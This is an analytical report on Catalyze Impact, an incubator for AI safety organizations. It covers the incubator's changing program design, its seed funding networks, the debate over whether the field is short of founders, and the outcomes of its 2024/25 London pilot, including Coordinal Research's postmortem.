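# Catalyze Impact's case for incubating new AI safety organizations, and what its pilot showed

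## What Catalyze Impact is and how its incubation program works

Catalyze Impact is a small nonprofit that helps people found organizations working on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from doing severe harm. Alexandra Bos started it in 2023. It is known mainly for a pilot program in the winter of 2024/25, which brought prospective founders together online and then in London. Catalyze Impact presented eleven young organizations from the program.

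AI safety organizations do different kinds of work. Apollo Research tests AI models and studies their inner workings, while Epoch AI investigates where the technology is heading. Others write software for keeping AI systems under control, or work on policy. They include both charities funded by donations and companies with investors. An incubator helps people start such organizations, usually by finding them co-founders, giving them advice and contacts, and introducing them to potential first funders. Catalyze modeled itself on Charity Entrepreneurship, which recruits would-be founders, pairs them up and helps them start charities based on ideas its researchers have already vetted.

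### From independent researchers to new organizations

Bos originally planned for Catalyze Impact to support independent researchers, who do AI safety research on a grant and without an employer. The plan appeared in a mid-2023 advertisement for a co-founder, with a deadline of 8 June. Bos estimated that only 100 to 300 people worldwide were doing AI safety research and blamed a lack of jobs, since existing research organizations found it hard to grow. People who had trained for the field could work independently, but that took a talent for fundraising, a lot of self-discipline and a tolerance for career risk, which have little to do with being good at research. Catalyze would help them raise grants and find peers and mentors, and would provide coaching and "fiscal sponsorship", in which an organization receives a researcher's grant, handles the administration and lends its name.

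One reader objected that half a dozen existing projects already did parts of this. Bos agreed, but said the added value came from combining them for people who had already been through a program like MATS, which trains AI safety researchers under mentors. Bos planned to start a pilot that July.

By late 2023, Catalyze Impact had changed its plan. *AI Safety Research Organization Incubation Program*, its call for expressions of interest, described a shortage of organizations as the bottleneck and proposed a program modeled on Charity Entrepreneurship's to address it. Catalyze was still concerned that trained people could not find research jobs, but it now wanted to create more employers instead of making life without one easier. In a funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors back projects in public, it explained that it had compared dozens of ways to build up the field before choosing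 incubation, and that independent research was a poor option for senior people with a mortgage and a family.

Money may have played a part too. In an undated comment on the EA Forum, effective altruism's discussion site, Bos asked whether the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, might back a small research group whose members would each fall short if they applied alone. If so, founding a group would give them access to grants they could not get separately. But Bos was only asking a question, and Catalyze did not give this as a reason.

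Bos had two partners by then. Kay Kozaronek had worked in business consulting, gone through MATS and co-founded a small research group, Cadenza Labs. Gábor Szórád had 15 years of operational experience, including leading teams of up to 8,200 people. Bos had led a student TEDx organization and reached the last round of Charity Entrepreneurship's selection process, roughly the top 3% of more than a thousand applicants. Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS and an unpaid adviser to Catalyze, supported a $15,000 grant to it through Manifund, although he noted that neither Bos nor Kozaronek had much experience founding or growing organizations. He did so partly because nobody else seemed eager to build this kind of incubator.

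### The program on paper and the program that ran

The version of the program that Catalyze Impact proposed to donors in late 2023 would last three months and take up to 20 participants. The first month would be online, with lectures and workshops on topics such as managing research, raising money and hiring. Participants would do the assignments together so they could find out whom they worked well with. They would then spend two months in London, ideally at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office for the field. There they would finish forming teams, start building their organizations and, toward the end, present their proposals to funders. The forum announcement added a third phase after London, with individual coaching and help with fundraising.

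Catalyze first planned to start the program in the first or second quarter of 2024, then in August. By mid-2024 it had raised about $130,000 of the $635,000 budgeted for the full version, and was planning what it called an adjusted program. Kidd had urged it to try something small first anyway. Meanwhile, it worked with founders one at a time. It ran a week-long product design sprint with a new organization that evaluates AI models, advised several others, and introduced founders to possible partners and funders. About 130 people had expressed interest in the program.

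Catalyze Impact opened applications later that year and extended the deadline to 8 September. Phase 1 would run online in November and December, and Phase 2 in London in January. The program would still last about three months, but the London part would be one month instead of two.

Joint projects also replaced lectures as the main activity of the online phase, which now served to test co-founders. Two people would develop a proposal for a research organization together and learn how well they worked as a team. Toward the end of Phase 1, each participant decided whether to commit to continuing with their co-founder, and Catalyze judged whether the pair was a good fit for London.

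That checkpoint is the most important change in the design, and a sensible one. Two founders who fall out after registering an organization and taking a donor's money leave a mess. If they discover in December, over video calls, that they don't work well together, they lose only a few weeks. Under the 2023 plan, people would still have been looking for partners in London while Catalyze paid for their accommodation. But the change also made the test weaker. Catalyze had argued in 2023 that spending time together in person helps people judge whether they fit, and greatly helps them build contacts in the field. In the new version, they had to choose a partner before spending that time together, although the testing was to continue in London.

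### Getting in, and what participants received

The 2023 plan divided applicants into researchers, who would propose an organization, and generalists with about two years or more of project management experience, who would help build it. A panel of outside experts would rate the proposals. In 2024 Catalyze Impact described three applicant profiles. Technical applicants had research or engineering experience and a good understanding of AI safety, for example from MATS. Operational or entrepreneurial generalists knew about areas such as finance, law and hiring, or had founded something before, and understood AI safety about as well as a graduate of an introductory course from BlueDot Impact, a training organization. "All-rounders" had some of both. Catalyze also wanted commitment, real concern about the worst outcomes from AI, and a willingness to change course in light of new information.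 More than 200 people applied for the pilot.

Applicants needed either a preliminary plan for an AI safety research organization or a willingness to join someone who had one. Catalyze's model, Charity Entrepreneurship, starts with ideas and then looks for people to carry them out, but Catalyze relied on applicants to bring the ideas. It could reject weak plans and help improve middling ones, but it had no obvious way to produce an organization working on a neglected problem if nobody applied with a plan for it.

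Catalyze Impact gave weight to applicants' motives to avoid founding another company that races to build more powerful AI. When a reader of the 2023 announcement asked how it would prevent this, it answered that it would select people for their values. It would also help them choose a legal structure, write a charter that makes it harder to drift into that race, and vet investors and board members.

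Participants could consult experienced mentors and advisers during office hours and request a stipend. Catalyze did not state the amount in its 2024 call, but the earlier proposal had budgeted $2,400 a month plus accommodation, and Catalyze called that stipend quite low. It worried that some participants could not afford to come to London without free housing. The pilot accepted founders of both companies and charities, from any country.

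### The two funding networks

A new organization with no track record has trouble raising its first money, and Catalyze listed this among the risks to its plan as early as 2023. To address it, Catalyze sought to gather its own funders. Its *AI Safety Seed Funding Network*, which appeared by 22 December 2024, invited people to join either of two groups. The Seed Funding Circle is for donors who can give nonprofits at least $15,000 a year. The Investor Network is for venture capitalists and angel investors (individuals who put their own money into young companies) who can invest at least $20,000 a year.

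Neither group is a fund, and members do not have to pay anything. In each round, members of the circle look at three to six proposals, mostly from Catalyze's own program, and each member decides separately what to support. Donors who feel unqualified to judge can have a "regrantor", an independent expert in AI safety, allocate their money. Catalyze Impact expected two rounds a year, each taking members two to ten hours, and scheduled the first for early February 2025, just after the London phase.

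Catalyze estimated that roughly $50,000 to $300,000 could launch a nonprofit. If donors each gave $15,000 a year, the minimum for joining the circle, and put it all into one organization, it would take four of them to launch the cheapest nonprofit and twenty to launch the most expensive. Funding a full round of three to six proposals would take $150,000 to $1.8 million. The circle therefore needs many members or a few who give far above the minimum, and even then Catalyze can't promise founders a particular sum, only an audience.

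For the companies, the pitch to investors relied partly on a forecast that the market for technology to make AI safe and governable would reach $276 billion by 2030. A number like that gives founders little to rely on, because it covers a whole industry and an investor in a three-month-old company wants to know who its first customer will be.

### After the pilot

In September 2025 Catalyze Impact announced that it would run several programs a year from 2026, each aimed at a particular gap in the field. It advertised for one person to lead the programs and another to find founders. Catalyze was still tiny, and each would be its second or third hire. Both would ideally start in early November and live in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Catalyze planned to open an American office by the end of the year. It now argued that the field had money but lacked talented founders.

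Six months later, on 20 March 2026, Catalyze's program page instead described "highly customized" one-to-one support for founders, according to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *The Program*. The page had no cohort dates or application deadline, only an invitation to get in touch. Catalyze still offered co-founder introductions, mentors, a stipend, access to the funding networks, and private sessions with people such as Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI. Its offer to help founders choose which problem to tackle was new, or at least much more prominent. Bos had also published a guide to choosing what to start and mentioned a list of founding opportunities that Catalyze keeps. This help with choosing ideas brings Catalyze closer to Charity Entrepreneurship's method and partly addresses the pilot's dependence on the ideas applicants brought. The scope had also grown from technical research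 organizations to "safety, security & resilience", with AI governance among the areas its founders worked in.

There is no good sign that the several programs a year happened, at least in the first half of 2026. In June the September hiring notice was still at the top of Bos's posts on the EA Forum. Bos had announced the funding networks and presented the pilot's organizations there, so a new cohort would probably have appeared there too. Catalyze did keep incubating in some form, since by March it counted about 15 organizations, compared with the pilot's eleven. The other four or so may have come from the individual support, though the count could also include groups Catalyze had helped before the pilot. The London pilot is the only cohort Catalyze has documented, and it is unclear whether it ran another in the second half of 2026 or what happened to the American office.

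Catalyze has also looked for founders beyond its own participants. Bos hosted public conversations with people who had built organizations. The event listing for Catalyze Impact's *Q&A with Dewi Erwan on AI Safety Entrepreneurship and Founding BlueDot Impact* shows 204 guests, and the listing for its *Q&A with Jacob Lagerros*, whose company secures the data centers that train and run AI models, shows 159. A similar evening before the pilot attracted about 40.

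Kidd's remark that nobody else was lining up to do this no longer holds. In July 2026 the research organization GovAI advertised a one-year salaried post for people who want to start something new in AI governance and safety. The post, described in *Entrepreneur-in-Residence* (GovAI, 2026), comes with $150,000 in seed funding from partner funders. *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (keesbrinkmans, 2026), dated 2 December, describes how a new team put together a two-week program for prospective co-founders in San Francisco. The first two days of advertising brought five sign-ups, three of them spam, but within the week the team had 30 participants and was turning people away.

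## Whether a shortage of founders holds AI safety back

All of these programs assume that AI safety has too few founders. Catalyze spread its argument for this over several proposals and announcements, but it comes to four steps:

1. More people have trained to do AI safety research than there are jobs for them.
2. Existing organizations grow too slowly to hire them.
3. So the field needs new organizations.
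4. People who could start one often lack a co-founder, some of the skills and the right contacts, and an incubator can help with all of these.

### From too few jobs to too few founders

The claim that AI safety has too few jobs never had much data behind it. In 2023 Catalyze Impact wrote that MATS graduates were largely unable to get research positions, and it feared that some would take jobs making AI more powerful instead. A reader asked for figures and was told only that MATS was still compiling them. A few months later Marius Hobbhahn (2023), in *There should be more AI safety orgs*, guessed that the field had 2 to 20 times as many capable people as places for them. Hobbhahn had just founded Apollo Research, and admitted to being biased and having no solid method. One reader was puzzled that organizations offered such high salaries if they had so many people to choose from.

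MATS now reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. This doesn't refute what Catalyze wrote in 2023, and MATS accepts so few applicants that its alumni ought to do well. But if there are still many capable people without jobs in the field, most of them are probably people the training programs rejected, and nobody has shown how many of those could do the work.

The claim that existing organizations grow slowly is stronger. Catalyze thought that growing was sometimes unwise as well as hard. A commenter on Hobbhahn's post had thought existing organizations should simply hire more people, but changed their mind after talking to a few of those organizations. Large organizations are harder to manage and take longer to change direction, and one team's mistakes can hurt the reputation of the others. These are decent reasons to want several organizations instead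 of one big one, but they also apply to new organizations as they grow. Two founders who want to employ twenty researchers have to grow their organization tenfold without managers or a track record, so founding organizations is a slow way to address a lack of jobs.

A need for more organizations doesn't by itself justify a program to create them. A reader Catalyze Impact addressed as Joe made this point in late 2023. Joe agreed that a great world would have many more AI safety organizations, but said only "maybe" to whether a wave of new ones, or a program like Catalyze's, would improve the actual world. Organizations differ enormously in how much good they do, and some do harm. Joe still liked the idea, and Catalyze promised to take the suggestions into account.

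Catalyze Impact asked people who had started an organization, or wanted to, what stood in their way, but it did not say how many people it asked. Some commenters on Hobbhahn's post clearly fit its description. One, who hoped to start a lab for interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models), reported applying to several incubators and investment funds without success, and thought a co-founder would have helped. Another, an experienced machine learning engineer tired of doing research alone, also wanted to start an organization. The engineer later added that the post had led to a good position, so a job would do just as well for some would-be founders.

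By September 2025, Catalyze Impact had dropped trained researchers without jobs from its pitch, writing that "while funding exists", too few founders were building the organizations the field urgently needed. The remedy was the same as in late 2023, but the reason for it and the standard for judging it had changed. If the problem is a lack of jobs, a competent group that hires five people and repeats other researchers' experiments is a success. Hobbhahn defended this as a fine way for a new group to spend its first year or so. But if the field is missing particular organizations, such a group hardly helps, however many people it employs.

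Catalyze also tends to make these diagnoses in recruitment notices. It blamed a lack of jobs when it was looking for someone to help run a service for independent researchers, a lack of organizations when it was looking for people to start them, and a lack of founders when it was hiring someone to find founders. Each diagnosis could still be right, but this is a reason to look for support from people who don't share Catalyze's interest in it.

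### Money that exists and money a founder can get

Some of that support comes from funders, although their evidence qualifies the phrase "while funding exists". In 2023 a senior program officer at Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, told Hobbhahn in a reply that Open Philanthropy wanted to spend more on AI safety but had a higher bar for funding people to start an organization than for funding the same people's training or career change. The officer said new organizations with young founders often brought complications that other grants did not. The officer was the only person at Open Philanthropy who worked mainly on technical research grants.

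Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, still has too few people to give away all its money. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser (lukeprog, 2026), who works on its AI grants, expected it to give about $1 billion to AI work in 2026 from its main donor alone. Dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions into the field over the next several years, but had too few advisers to find and vet projects. The blogger Scott Alexander objected that five well-known organizations could readily use another $10 million. Muehlhauser replied that an organization could have a budget gap because it wanted other donors, the extra work didn't meet the funder's standard, or nobody had had time to review its request. A founder with no track record can therefore run out of money even when the field has plenty.

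Muehlhauser also called available founders "another bottleneck". Coefficient Giving has a list of dozens of projects it wants somebody to start, such as a credible scorecard of AI companies, and it has not received good applications for many of them. This is better evidence for Catalyze's claim than anything Catalyze has published, even though it too comes from a hiring notice, because a funder that searches for founders learns firsthand how hard they are to find. But Coefficient Giving starts with the gap and then headhunts someone to fill it, often from outside its own circle. Muehlhauser thinks more grantmakers would mean more founders, because the grantmakers would have more time to search. Coefficient Giving lacks people willing and able to carry out a particular plan, whereas Catalyze's pilot asked applicants to bring their own.

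In mid-2026 Austin Chen took a view closer to Catalyze's in *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*. Chen was about to launch an incubator for software projects, and kept meeting undergraduates who had heard that a lot of money was coming and wanted to help distribute it. Chen advised them to start something that could use the money, because organizations, people and good ideas become scarce when money is plentiful.

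### Kidd's case for founders

Ryan Kidd, the MATS co-director who supported Catalyze's 2023 grant, made the fullest case for founders in *AI safety undervalues founders* (Kidd, November 2025). He argued that the field rewards the wrong people. Researchers tend to get more status, better pay, and easier access to offices and advisers than founders do. Many of the founders the field does admire, such as Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research and Beth Barnes of METR, mostly do research themselves. Podcasts and career guides rarely cover people who build training programs. People skeptical and cautious enough to worry about AI catastrophe are also rarely the kind who charm investors and ship a rough first product. If so, the field has to make a special effort to attract founders, because few of the people it already attracts will become founders on their own.

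According to Kidd's numbers from MATS, mentor applications are growing 2.2-fold a year and fellow applications 1.8-fold, but what Kidd calls deployed research talent is growing only 1.25-fold. Kidd wants AI safety to grow 10- to 100-fold in eight years, but at 1.25-fold a year it would grow about sixfold.

The gap is real, but it is much less clear that more founders would close it. Applying takes little effort, so a rising number of applications may include many weak ones. Mentor applications are growing fastest, and MATS accepted only 27% of mentors for its winter 2026 program. If many of the rest were good, the obvious remedy is to expand MATS, which takes money, staff and desks but no new founder. The need for founders also depends on the growth target. Growing tenfold in eight years takes about 1.33-fold growth a year, which existing organizations might manage with some effort. Many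 new institutions look necessary only for hundredfold growth, which takes about 1.78-fold a year.

Kidd's essay opens with a warning that it contains "a lot of hot takes" with less support than Kidd would like, and it declares an obvious conflict of interest, since Kidd is a founder and field-builder. The conflict extends to the essay's recommendations of Catalyze, which Kidd advises, and Halcyon Futures, where Kidd also lists an advisory role. In April 2026 the website AISafety.com added a page of help for founders, largely at Kidd's suggestion. Its announcement, *Resources for starting and growing an AI safety org* (2026), was more cautious than the essay and called a lack of organizations "at least partly" the bottleneck.

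The numbers are less persuasive than an anecdote Kidd told in answer to the objection that great founders need no help. In the winter of 2021/22, Kidd attended a workshop run by Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the forum LessWrong. Kidd thought it would have been hard, without the workshop, to make the connections and good impressions that later helped MATS grow. Not knowing the right people can evidently hold back a capable founder, and an incubator can supply contacts. But this is one founder's recollection, and it concerns a workshop, which costs much less than a three-month program.

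### What the critics replied

The essay started a long argument on LessWrong. One commenter agreed that many more people should start organizations but found Kidd's reasons weak. The commenter wrote that anyone who merely wants the field to grow can work for Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which "can consume tons of talent". Kidd answered that a great founder would do more by starting a research organization or a training program. That may well be right, but it doesn't address the commenter's point about where everyone else could work.

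The same commenter thought that sending more people to the big AI companies would have quite bad consequences. This concern gives Kidd's side a better argument than the one from growth. If safety research needs people who don't depend on the companies they study, vacancies at those companies don't meet that need, and somebody has to found alternatives. Another commenter pointed out that a new employee usually adds only the difference between them and the next-best candidate, whereas an organization might not exist without its founder. How much a founder adds depends on what the organization does, since most of its work would get done anyway if three others were already doing the same thing.

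Kidd and the critic also disagreed about how growth affects quality. Kidd said that MATS had raised its bar with every program, and that its acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025. The critic replied that the rate would also fall if more people were learning to game the selection, and thought the typical participant had become a worse contributor to the field. Someone who had attended both the fourth and the eighth program guessed that quality had slipped slightly, saying the fourth had more people who stood out but also more who were very incompetent. Kidd saw better technical skill and a shift from theory toward experiments. Both sides may be describing the same change and disagreeing about whether it is good, which more data on test scores won't settle.

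Other commenters doubted that a founder's influence on other people is always welcome. One had spent much of 2018 to 2020 helping with recruitment workshops, hoping to have that kind of influence. The clearest result was a participant who arrived uninterested in AI safety, left intending to work on it, and a few months later took a job at OpenAI making its models more capable. The commenter still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm.

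#### Whether newcomers can found well

The objection most relevant to Catalyze came from a commenter whom Kidd had once recruited as a MATS mentor. The commenter argued that a junior employee can rely on more experienced colleagues, while a founder constantly has to decide what is worth doing, usually with nobody to defer to and little feedback when a decision is wrong. The commenter would generally advise people to spend some time in the field before founding something, and could hardly think of an organization that had gone well without at least one highly experienced and competent co-founder. The commenter also thought founding was already fairly prestigious, at least for people who seemed to have some momentum.

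Kidd replied that people learn founding, like research, mostly by doing it, and that some researchers who could become good founders never try because others discourage them. Kidd also reminded the commenter that they had few papers and little mentoring experience when MATS took a chance on them. But a new founder who does badly may waste several people's next two years, whereas a bad new mentor wastes only a few fellows' summer. When pressed, Kidd agreed that strong researchers should found research organizations, and claimed only that training, advocacy and product companies might need less expertise. Someone answered that people who don't understand the field shouldn't be building it.

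The examples did little to settle the disagreement. Apollo Research, for instance, could be evidence for Kidd or for the critics, depending on what counts as experience. When a reader asked whether it had anyone highly experienced at the start, someone named its chief operating officer, who joined soon after it began. Someone else objected that the officer's experience was not in AI safety.

Catalyze's design partly meets this objection. The commenter accepted founders who lack expertise as long as they team up with somebody who has it, and Catalyze pairs generalists with technical people. But the technical person Catalyze had in mind might be a recent MATS graduate, who would fall well short of "highly experienced". If the commenter is right, Catalyze would do better to look for a few veterans who have never thought of founding anything than to help a larger number of beginners find each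 other. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong holds incubators themselves to a similar standard. In the conversation with Chen, Habryka recalled advising perhaps two dozen people not to start an incubator, usually because they had never produced valuable work in the field they wanted to incubate.

#### Who tells a nonprofit that it is wrong

A company that makes something useless eventually runs out of customers, but one commenter argued that an AI safety nonprofit gets its feedback from funders, the big AI companies and what is prestigious in the San Francisco Bay Area, which those companies heavily influence. Most money for rapid growth came from Open Philanthropy, whose outlook the commenter considered close to Anthropic's. The commenter therefore expected founders who mainly want to build something large to drift toward work that those funders and companies like. The commenter had more faith in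 researchers who reluctantly start a team because they see more necessary work than they can do themselves, but doubted that Kidd's proposals would attract them.

Kidd liked this comment and conceded part of it. MATS tries to resist the pull by choosing mentors who disagree with one another and requiring people to declare conflicts of interest. These measures are sensible for a training program with dozens of mentors, but a two-person nonprofit that needs its next grant in eight months can't do much with them.

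Chen would rather start companies, because they have to provide something of value to earn revenue. It isn't clear that this helps. One of Kidd's critics expected that ideas able to attract venture capital would often sound good and do nothing for safety. Many of the customers for a safety product are also the AI companies, so the market will push founders toward what those companies want to buy. The commenter who wrote the longest reply said that a young founder in AI safety will by default end up making practice tasks for training the big companies' models. Kidd knew of only two companies with roots in AI safety that made such tasks, compared with about 150 organizations that promote AI safety. The critic answered that the business had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more would appear within a year or two.

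#### The fifth evaluations company

The last main objection is about founders' ideas. A commenter who agreed with Kidd that AI safety undervalues building things saw no point in founding a fifth evaluations organization, which would test AI models for dangerous abilities or behavior. On this view, the reason to found an organization is to work on a problem everyone else has neglected, and asking around won't reveal one. Founders who follow Kidd's advice to join an incubator, circulate a one-page pitch, collect feedback and talk to investors will learn what the field already believes.

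Joe had predicted much the same in 2023, before Catalyze had run anything. Even if starting any sort of organization became easier, Joe expected founders to keep picking the easiest ones, which are seldom the most neglected. Joe blamed funding in particular. A group with six months of money to look for a new approach will choose something safe, because it may cease to exist if the search fails. Joe thought two years of guaranteed support was a more realistic minimum.

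Kidd disagreed on two counts. Kidd wrote that many founders and funders have a list of things they wish somebody would build, so asking them does uncover gaps. Kidd also thought another evaluations company would be welcome, because only three or four were of a decent size, new models were coming out constantly, and there were whole areas to specialize in, such as biological risk or the manipulation of people. Coefficient Giving has a list of gaps that includes more specialized outside auditors, which supports Kidd on both points. A critic could object that a funder's list is likely to reflect the field's conventional opinions, but a well-known problem can still be short of people, as testing AI models seems to be. The objection is stronger against incubators that hope for new research directions, because a founder can't get those from anybody's list.

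### The facts in dispute

Much of this disagreement is empirical. One open question is how many people still cannot get work in AI safety even though a good employer would want them. MATS could start by tracking the applicants it narrowly rejected. If most of them found useful work within a year, the original argument about jobs would fail, and the case for founders would rest entirely on the organizations the field lacks.

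Another is how organizations founded by newcomers have done compared with those that had a veteran among the founders. So far both sides have only cited individual examples. It would be tedious but not difficult to list every AI safety organization founded since, say, 2022, with its founders' previous experience, what it worked on and whether it still exists. The list would also show how many took up a problem that nobody else was working on, but not whether their work was any good. The longest reply to Kidd offered a practical way to judge that, a bet on how seven organizations that Halcyon Futures helped launch will have turned out in five years, with a small panel of trusted outsiders as judges.

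Even if founders are scarce, an incubator like Catalyze's could achieve little if the people it accepts would have founded the same organizations without it.

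## What the London pilot produced

At least two of the pilot's eleven organizations already existed when it began. TamperSec, which builds enclosures that detect tampering with AI hardware, had been working full-time since September 2024, two months before the program started, and had three other backers. Netholabs records brain activity in mice to build software models of brains, and by the end of the pilot it was planning its third animal research facility. Lyra Research, by contrast, was one person with some early prototypes. Catalyze Impact later counted all three among the eleven organizations it said the pilot had incubated.

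Catalyze Impact did not say how many people took part, but it named sixteen founders. The table describes each organization as Catalyze presented it after the program, and the last column gives the latest known news. A public benefit corporation is a company whose charter commits it to a social purpose as well as profit.

| Organization | Purpose | Founders | Legal form | Money sought | Latest known status |
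|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiser Human | Testing safeguards for AI systems | 2 | Probably nonprofit | $400,000 | Finished a first paper in 2025 and planned more research |
| [Stealth] | Automating safety research | 1 | Public benefit corporation | $400,000 | Became part of Coordinal Research, which wound down in 2026 |
| TamperSec | Protecting AI hardware from tampering | 1 | Company | Up to $2 million | Hiring in early 2025; nothing later found |
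| Netholabs | Emulating brains in software | 3 | Company | Not stated | Now says it is building general intelligence |
| More Light | Protecting whistleblowers at AI companies | 1 | Nonprofit | About $700,000 | Not checked |
| Lyra Research | Automating safety research | 1 | Probably nonprofit | $100,000 | Became part of Coordinal Research, which wound down in 2026 |
| Luthien | Software for keeping AI under control | 1 | Nonprofit | $500,000 | Became a company in early 2026; apparently closed by that summer |
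| Live Theory | Research methods that adapt to context | 1 | Nonprofit for now | $100,000–500,000 | Not checked |
| Anchor Research | Testing AI agents that run for days or weeks | 1 | Probably nonprofit | $50,000–200,000 | Not checked |
| Aintelope | Safety mechanisms modeled on animal and human behavior | 2 | Nonprofit | 475,000 (no currency given) | Not checked |
| AI Leadership Collective | Fellowships for safety-minded staff at AI companies | 2 | Nonprofit | $264,000–532,000 | One co-founder had seed funding for a communications project in 2025 |

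Seven of the eleven had a single founder, although Catalyze Impact had planned for participants to arrive in London in pairs. Either Catalyze let some people come alone or pairs broke up once they got there. At least one pair did break up. Ronak Mehta of Lyra Research found a partner during the program, but they had parted by around the end of January. In 2023, when Catalyze gave reasons an incubated organization might fail to have much impact, it listed poor co-founder fit first.

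The projects were better chosen than critics of newcomers might have expected. Only Anchor Research was mainly another evaluations group, and it said few people were studying its question. Few other organizations were protecting whistleblowers or building tamper-proof boxes for AI chips. But two of the eleven, Lyra and [Stealth], proposed nearly the same platform for automating safety research, and that idea would soon have much larger competitors.

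### The money and the targets

Ten of the organizations said how much funding they wanted, roughly $4.5 million to $5.8 million in total. In a 2025 progress report, Catalyze Impact gave early results for three it considered promising. Luthien had secured nearly $190,000, Coordinal Research (formed by the founders of Lyra and [Stealth]) $110,000, and Wiser Human $15,000, less than 4% of what it had asked for. Catalyze credited all of this funding to its Seed Funding Circle.

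In March 2025 Luthien said it had raised about $160,000, of which $150,000 was a single grant from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. The fund may well have belonged to the circle, but a circle that depends on one large member is more fragile than its total suggests. The grant was also meant to attract other donors, and it may have done so. Luthien's founder, Jai Dhyani, later reported a further $30,000 grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the donation record on Dhyani's Manifund profile shows about $170,000 more, bringing the total to roughly $360,000.

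In its 2023 proposal, Catalyze aimed for at least 30% of the organizations to raise over $1 million each within a year, which would mean four in a cohort of eleven. Catalyze has not reported that any did. According to Longterm Wiki's copy of Catalyze's March 2026 program page, most of the roughly 15 organizations Catalyze then counted had raised six- or seven-figure sums. That range runs from $100,000 to just under $10 million, so the cohort could have easily beaten the target or fallen far short of it. TamperSec and Netholabs could have raised large sums from investors without announcing it. Still, if four organizations had met the target, Catalyze would have had good reason to report it.

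Catalyze set its targets for a more ambitious program than the one it ran, so missing them is no disgrace. But the 2025 report does not discuss the targets, so outsiders have to work out the results for themselves.

Catalyze also wanted 60% of participants to find a co-founder through the program and still be working with them four months after it ended. It did not report the result, but based on a rough estimate from the list of founders, it probably missed this target. Nine of the sixteen founders were in teams. Mehta and Jacques Thibodeau, the founder of [Stealth], also began working together as the program was ending and continued until October 2025, which brings the total to eleven, or 69%. That would reach the target if every team had met through Catalyze and lasted the four months, but Netholabs' three founders very likely knew each other already. Without them the figure is eight out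 of sixteen, or 50%, and every participant who left the program without founding anything lowers it further.

The research target was at least four papers at leading machine learning conferences, such as NeurIPS, within two years, which gives the cohort until early 2027. Wiser Human completed its first project with a paper on safeguards for AI agents, but did not mention a conference. It spent the project's whole grant on computing for 60,000 tests. Aintelope had planned two or three publications by the end of 2025. The target fits this cohort badly because Catalyze wrote it for a program of technical research groups, and a hardware company or a charity for whistleblowers can do excellent work without publishing a paper.

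Catalyze also did not report whether it met three other targets. It wanted at least eight suitable researchers and eight suitable entrepreneurs to take part, over 80% of graduates to recommend the program, and participants to leave with an average of twenty new contacts they could ask for a favor. Catalyze surveyed its participants, and a short survey would have made these targets easy to check.

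### How participants rated the program

The survey results Catalyze chose to publish are very good. Participants estimated that the program sped up their path to founding an organization by about 11 months on average. After the online phase, 66% said their time in it had been at least three times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done, and 85% said so after London.

The 11-month average is hard to interpret because each participant had to guess how quickly they would have progressed without Catalyze. Catalyze Impact later reworded the result, saying the program had either enabled people to found their organization or sped them up by 11 months on average. Participants who thought they would never have founded anything alone could not have reported a number of months, so the average may leave out the people who benefited most. It may also be inflated by a few very large guesses.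 Catalyze didn't publish the individual answers or how many people gave them.

The rise from 66% to 85% may have little to do with London. People who got little out of the online phase were presumably less likely to pass the checkpoint that ended it. If thirteen of twenty people gave a high rating in the first survey and five of the other seven then dropped out, the share of high ratings would rise from 65% to 87% with no change in anyone's rating.

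The pilot also had no comparison group, such as applicants Catalyze had narrowly rejected. And the participants were rating a program that had just given them free help and was introducing them to donors, which tends to raise ratings.

Even so, three times as valuable is a high bar, and some of the testimonials are specific. Dhyani started with no idea how to build a company or a nonprofit, and within three months of the program's end had more than a year of runway. Francesca Gomez of Wiser Human said that weekly sessions with mentors gave the team candid criticism it could not have got elsewhere, and that the materials they produced were later used in larger grant applications. Mehta made the strongest claim: "I cannot imagine a scenario where Coordinal would exist without Catalyze."

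### What happened to Coordinal Research

Coordinal Research no longer operates. In May 2026, Mehta published a frank postmortem of what went wrong.

Mehta had finished MATS in the fall of 2024 and decided to quit a job as a machine learning engineer. As part of applying to Catalyze, Mehta scored possible projects against weighted criteria. The exercise led Mehta to an idea they had not really considered before, a platform that would automate AI safety research. A researcher would ask it to repeat a published experiment with some change, and it would write the code, run the experiment and report the results. Catalyze had relied on applicants to bring their own ideas, but its application process helped to produce Mehta's.

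After the first partnership ended, Mehta and Thibodeau spent much of the first half of 2025 building a demonstration and writing grant applications, none of which succeeded. During this time, Mehta paid for computing out of personal savings.

The money finally came from a funder who had heard both founders' pitches at Catalyze and turned both down. Mehta thought the rejections were reasonable because the pitches had not been very good. In April a contact from a co-working space put them back in touch, and Mehta won the funder over with an email that took about three hours to write. With some help from others, the founders raised $125,000 as an investment that would later convert to shares. They had debated for months whether to be a charity or a company, until Mehta got tired of the question and registered a company in a day.

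Catalyze instead reported $110,000 from members of its Seed Funding Circle and called Coordinal a nonprofit. The other $15,000 could have come from outside the circle, and Catalyze may have written its report before the company existed. It is harder to tell how much credit Catalyze deserves for the funding, because it introduced the founders to the funder, but the funder turned them down at Catalyze and said yes after somebody else reintroduced them.

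Mehta reckoned that more than half of the $125,000 went on computing and contractors. That left at most about $62,000, or some $5,000 a month each for two people over six months. In September the two joined another startup program, 50/50, where the AI safety founders learned that they would have to give up much of their safety vision to attract serious investment. Mehta and Thibodeau split up in October. Mehta started again with a new co-founder in November and parted from them in late January 2026. Both separations were amicable, but each took time and legal work. Mehta had worked with three partners in little more than a year, counting the one from the Catalyze program.

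Mehta then made a last attempt alone, trying to show that the system could do research engineering and to build an app that anyone could use. Mehta tested the system on RE-Bench, a set of tasks from the evaluation organization METR on which a score of 1 matches a reference solution. The average score rose from 0.547 to 1.624 in a month, at a cost of about $30,000. A friend who tried the app in February could not work out the interface, and Mehta, by then burned out, decided to stop unless someone paid for the work.

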